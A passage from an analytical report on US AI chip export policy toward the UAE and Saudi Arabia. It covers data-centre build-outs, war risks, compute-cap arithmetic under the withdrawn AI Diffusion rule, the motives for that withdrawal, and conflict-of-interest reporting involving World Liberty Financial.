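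Humain has also made deals with Nvidia's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported a partnership with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026, in addition to the 500-megawatt AMD agreement. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* describes a further phase of up to 250 megawatts with AMD and Cisco, which would start coming online in the second half of 2027.

Construction is at an early stage. By September 2026 Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

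A financing deal in November supports the same conclusion. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a blog post, reports that the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. At the October program's ratio of chips to power, 25 megawatts would support about 8,000 chips. Humain told the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026) that its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule despite the war.

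### War damage, power and the first 200 megawatts

The debate of May 2025 had focused on China, but the war that began in February 2026 exposed the data centers to military attack. Iran answered American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September.

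In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map that purported to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack during the war.

The Reuters investigation *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) found that Emirati officials were redesigning the campus. Four sources said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses. Work on the first phase would continue, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that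 the details were under continuous review.

Dispersing the chips would also make them harder to audit, because inspectors would have to visit more sites, including some that are underground or also house military data.

Electricity is another constraint. The campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously at 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) equates the campus's full demand to a quarter of the country's current consumption. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026), a newswire release, claims that even the 1-gigawatt project needs more power than the country had forecast. Because the release is promotional, Zanon's comparison is safer to rely on. Spreading the data centers out might ease the load on any one part of the grid, but it would not reduce total demand.

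There is no public confirmation that the first 200 megawatts are running. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected to operate that year. The most detailed public tracking is *OpenAI Stargate UAE* by Epoch AI, a research group that follows data centers through satellite images and company statements. It listed the site's current capacity as zero on November 18 and still classed the site as under construction on November 23.

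But Epoch AI's newest image dates from November 16, 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI projected from their progress that both would be operating by December 1, 2026, with 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. It expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. The zero is therefore only weak evidence that the buildings are idle, and because the December date is a projection, it doesn't show that they are operating.

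### Chip-control bills in Congress

Congress could still tighten the terms. The AI Overwatch Act would let lawmakers block some chip exports to adversaries, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, so it is less relevant to the Gulf. None had become law by mid-November 2026, when their supporters were trying to attach them to the annual defense bill.

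Hancock reports that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month gave those supporters a new opportunity. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the bills, and John Moolenaar called for chip controls in the defense bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts while paying more attention to compliance and announcing fewer new deals.

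### Promises, approvals and deliveries

| May 2025 promise or reported term | What Washington has authorized | What is documented as delivered or built |
|---|---|---|
| UAE campus of 5 gigawatts | Chips without a license for listed companies since July 2026, with no published limit | Two buildings partly complete in November 2025; later phases under redesign, according to Reuters |
| Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts in 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no license needed from July 2026 to April 6, 2027 | A first batch of chips for the UAE, with size and recipient unknown; no confirmation that the 200 megawatts are running |
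| 500,000 chips a year for the UAE (reported, never official) | No published quota; 60,400 A100 equivalents for Microsoft in September 2025 | Total unknown |
| Emirati investment to match the UAE's data centers with American ones | No export license needed | Promise reaffirmed in July 2026; amount of matching capacity unknown |
| Humain and Nvidia: 18,000 GB300s, then several hundred thousand chips and up to 500 megawatts | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; later licenses unknown | Deliveries unknown; work begun on 100 megawatts at Oxagon |
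| Humain and AMD: 500 megawatts over five years | Unknown | Operating capacity unknown; up to 250 megawatts more planned from 2027 |
| Humain and Amazon: "AI Zone" worth more than $5 billion | Unknown | Unknown |
| Humain and Qualcomm: data centers and a chip design center | Unknown | Unknown; 200 megawatts planned from 2026 |

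## Whether the rule was withdrawn to make the deals possible

The claim that the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion rule to make the Gulf deals possible depends on whether the rule was an obstacle to the deals and whether the administration withdrew it for that reason. Comparing the rule's limits with the number of chips in the deals largely settles the first question. The motive is harder to establish, because several groups wanted the rule gone and the administration had to make a decision about it soon anyway, before its compliance date.

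### How much the rule would have blocked

Nvidia's B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so the reported Emirati quota converts as follows:

500,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = 18 billion TPP a year

That is 23 times the country cap of 790 million TPP, which was meant to last through 2027.

The GB300, the chip Commerce authorized in November 2025, is harder to convert into H100 equivalents. Its speed on 16-bit numbers gives a TPP of about 40,000, the basis for counting it as 2.5 H100s. But its unusually high speed on 4-bit numbers gives a TPP of about 60,000, and BIS counts the highest value. The table shows both values.

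| Chips | TPP | Multiple of the country cap | Compared with the limit for one national validated end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported UAE quota, one year: 500,000 B200s | 18 billion | 23 | More than four times the end-2026 limit |
| G42's fifth, one year: 100,000 B200s | 3.6 billion | 4.6 | Within the end-2026 limit |
| G42's fifth, three years: 300,000 B200s | 10.8 billion | 14 | About twice the 2027 limit |
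| American companies' share, three years: 1.2 million B200s | 43.2 billion | 55 | Would need nine companies at the 2027 limit |
| November 2025 authorization, per company: 35,000 GB300s | 1.4 to 2.1 billion | 1.8 to 2.7 | Within the limit by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Humain's first 18,000 GB300s | 0.7 to 1.1 billion | 0.9 to 1.4 | Within the limit from the third quarter of 2025 |

The chips that Commerce is known to have authorized in 2025 could therefore have gone to the Gulf under the rule. G42 and Humain would each have needed validated status for 35,000 GB300s, but Microsoft's September licenses would have fit under the ordinary country cap. Even the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 253,000 H100s, come to about 4 billion TPP, less than the 4.27 billion that one validated company could have held by the end of 2026 under the Bureau of Industry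 and Security's published schedule.

Under the reported quota, G42 would have reached the rule's ceiling less than halfway through its three-year share. The share would exceed the ceiling by even more if G42 bought faster chips later, as Bloomberg's sources evidently expected. The rule also would not have allowed the license-free access that G42 has had since July 2026, which has no published cap.

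The rule's limits were looser for American companies. Each could have applied for national status in the UAE, and nine of them together could have held 45.6 billion TPP there in 2027, slightly more than their whole reported share. That is a theoretical maximum, because BIS would have had to approve each company. Companies with universal status could have placed no more than 7% of their worldwide computing power in any one middle-tier country. To place a single year's share in the UAE under that limit, they would have needed the equivalent of about 13 million H100s worldwide, and for three years' share about 39 million. How much of the plan they could have carried out with universal status depends on how fast they expanded elsewhere.

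Ownership also mattered, because the rule counted chips against the company that owned them. If G42 had bought the entire quota and rented four-fifths of it to American companies, all 54 billion TPP would have counted against G42, more than ten times its 2027 limit. The rule was a much larger obstacle to a campus with Emirati-owned chips than to one where American companies brought their own.

### Whether a government agreement would have been enough

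The rule already allowed an agreement between governments to double the UAE's country cap, but the doubled cap would still have covered less than a tenth of one year's reported quota. An agreement would have been more useful as a step toward national validated status, because Washington could seek assurances from the host government before granting that status. The Biden administration had tried and failed to reach a broad agreement with the UAE, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The framework that the two governments signed on May 15 might have provided the missing agreement.

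For anything larger, BIS would have had to amend the rule, but it could have done so for the Gulf alone. It had issued the rule in January as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented, and it could have used another to raise the UAE's cap or move the country into the top tier. It could also have postponed the compliance date while negotiations continued. In July 2026, BIS wrote special terms for the UAE even though the AI Diffusion rule had not been formally repealed.

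Five days before the withdrawal, the Carnegie Endowment proposed a revision of this kind. It would have kept the tiers, added Israel, Poland and Switzerland to the favored group, raised India's cap, and dropped the 7% limit for trusted American companies. Carnegie's analysts also wanted to use chips to bargain with the Gulf states, for example by asking them to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies.

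The largest version of the UAE deal needed an exception to the rule's caps, but it did not require Washington to lift them for some 120 countries. That is a reason to doubt that the Gulf deals were the only motive for withdrawing the rule.

### From the Emirati pledge to the withdrawal

Emirati officials were asking for more chips two months before Trump's trip. On March 18, 2025, Trump received Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, in the Oval Office. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) records that the UAE committed after the meeting to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in the United States. AGBI (2025), a Gulf business publication, reported that a main aim of the visit was to persuade the administration to relax its chip restrictions, and quoted an analyst who thought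 the sheikh might propose an AI agreement between the two governments. Middle East Eye also described the visit as an effort to change the administration's mind about the restrictions.

In March Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, expressed interest in making export controls part of trade talks, Verdict reported. By late April officials were considering replacing the rule's tiers with a worldwide licensing system and agreements between governments, according to a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters' sources stressed that the plans could change. Freifeld wrote in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* that removing the tiers could make chips an even stronger bargaining tool in trade talks.

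The Emiratis apparently knew of this idea already. Combs (2025), in *AI chip export rules*, cites a person familiar with the UAE's AI plans who said that the Reuters report matched what American officials had been telling the Emirates about possible options. The same person said that Washington had not given specifics or settled on a policy.

The most direct evidence of a Gulf motive appeared on May 8. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) cited people familiar with the plans, who said the administration would not enforce the rule and was drafting a replacement, which would probably center on direct negotiations with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The reporters wrote that the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge had "bent the conversation in the country's favor" and that Trump might announce work on a chip agreement while there. One source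 expected officials to announce the repeal as early as that day, before the trip.

Commerce announced the withdrawal on May 13, when Trump was in Riyadh. The rule's compliance date, May 15, was the day Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi and the US and UAE signed their AI framework. Dent (2025), in *President Trump's Gulf Trip*, called the withdrawal a "welcome relief for the Emiratis".

This sequence shows that officials were discussing the caps and the Gulf agreements together. The closeness of the dates adds little evidence that the rule was withdrawn to make the deals possible. When BIS published the rule in January, it gave companies 120 days to comply, and an administration that disliked the rule for any reason would have wanted to act before that deadline.

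### Stated reasons and other pressures

Commerce's stated reasons for withdrawing the rule were not specific to the Gulf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world". The announcement did not mention the UAE, Saudi Arabia or the president's trip. In January 2026, Commerce told GAO that it had acted to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects and to maintain American leadership in AI.

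David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, came closer to linking the withdrawal to the deals. In Riyadh, he said that winning the AI race required the biggest possible "partner ecosystem", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US explore ways to build next generation of AI*. "We need our friends like the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia," he added, and he cited the rule's withdrawal as a break with the previous approach. He also argued that the policy behind the rule was meant to keep chips from countries of concern, never to capture friends and allies, Economy Middle East reported. Two months later he defended the change again in these terms, telling an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania that Biden's approach had hurt the Gulf's ambitions (Combs, 2025, *Do we have to alienate everybody?*).

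These remarks show that Sacks, a senior official, saw the withdrawal as good for the Gulf partnerships. He did not say that any particular deal had depended on it, and his argument about friends and allies applies equally to India or Poland.

American companies had opposed the rule from the start. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February that it would help China spread its own AI technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump that month and discussed semiconductor policy, though Combs noted that the details of the talks were unknown. Nvidia wanted complete repeal, not just an exception for the Gulf. Oracle also stood to gain outside the Gulf, because it was planning an expansion in Malaysia that would have exceeded the rule's limits, according to Bloomberg Law.

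Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, rejected the companies' complaint about lost revenue, arguing that demand for AI chips was so strong that Nvidia had done "just fine". He may be right about Nvidia's total sales, but strong sales would not have made the company less eager to end the caps.

India and Israel had also objected to being left out of the most favored group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In legal terms, such countries gained more from the withdrawal than the Gulf states did, because most buyers in India, Israel and Poland no longer faced a license requirement for these chips, while buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under the 2023 controls.

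That difference gave Washington an advantage in the Gulf. Just Security attributed American leverage in the negotiations to the older license requirement. Once Commerce had set the caps aside, officials could offer the UAE any number of chips and still refuse to license them if the terms were poor. The withdrawal therefore suited country-by-country bargaining, which officials had been considering since at least April.

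On this evidence, the Gulf negotiations probably influenced the decision to withdraw the rule and officials' plans for replacing it. But Nvidia's campaign, complaints from allies and the administration's dislike of a Biden-era regulation could plausibly have ended the rule by May 15 without any Gulf deal. These factors don't explain as well why officials expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to be at the center of the replacement.

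### Emirati money and World Liberty Financial

A more serious allegation is that Emirati payments to businesses owned by the Trump and Witkoff families influenced chip policy. It concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the two families helped found in 2024. Zach Witkoff, one of the founders, is the son of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

In March 2025 MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, agreed to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On May 1, at a conference in Dubai, Zach Witkoff announced that MGX would pay with World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token that the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer keeps the customers' dollars in reserve and can earn interest on them. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.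 Commerce announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule on May 13, 12 days after Witkoff's announcement.

In *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals* (2025), The New York Times reported that Steve Witkoff had argued for giving the UAE access to chips while his family's company was benefiting from MGX's money. The newspaper found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

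In *'Spy Sheikh' Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier and more direct payment: an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025, and $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. Neither side had disclosed the purchase. The president's family was therefore already in business with Tahnoon, who was seeking a change in American chip policy, when Trump received him in March to discuss investment and AI.

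Everyone named has denied any connection. World Liberty confirmed the investment but said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had been involved in it, and that it had nothing to do with the administration's chip decisions. The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children, that there was no conflict of interest, and that Witkoff complied with government ethics rules. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he had not known about the investment and that his sons handled such matters. A person familiar with the sheikh's investment told the Journal that nobody had discussed it with Trump.

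Senator Elizabeth Warren described the stake as corruption. She demanded that the administration reverse its chip approvals for the UAE and that Witkoff, Sacks and Lutnick testify before Congress. In May 2026 Warren had GAO's decision on the withdrawal printed in the Congressional Record (2026). That decision supports her complaint that Commerce bypassed Congress, but GAO did not examine why Commerce withdrew the rule.

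The reporting documents a serious conflict of interest, because a foreign official paid the president's family while seeking a decision from the president's government. The denials do not remove that conflict, since Trump could benefit from the family's business without managing it. But neither newspaper reported a message, meeting or witness connecting the payments to the AI Diffusion rule. The allegation also fits the UAE approvals better than the rule's withdrawal. Sheikh Tahnoon needed favorable treatment for G42 and MGX, and BIS has since promised to review their license applications favorably. He gained nothing obvious from the removal of caps on India or Poland.
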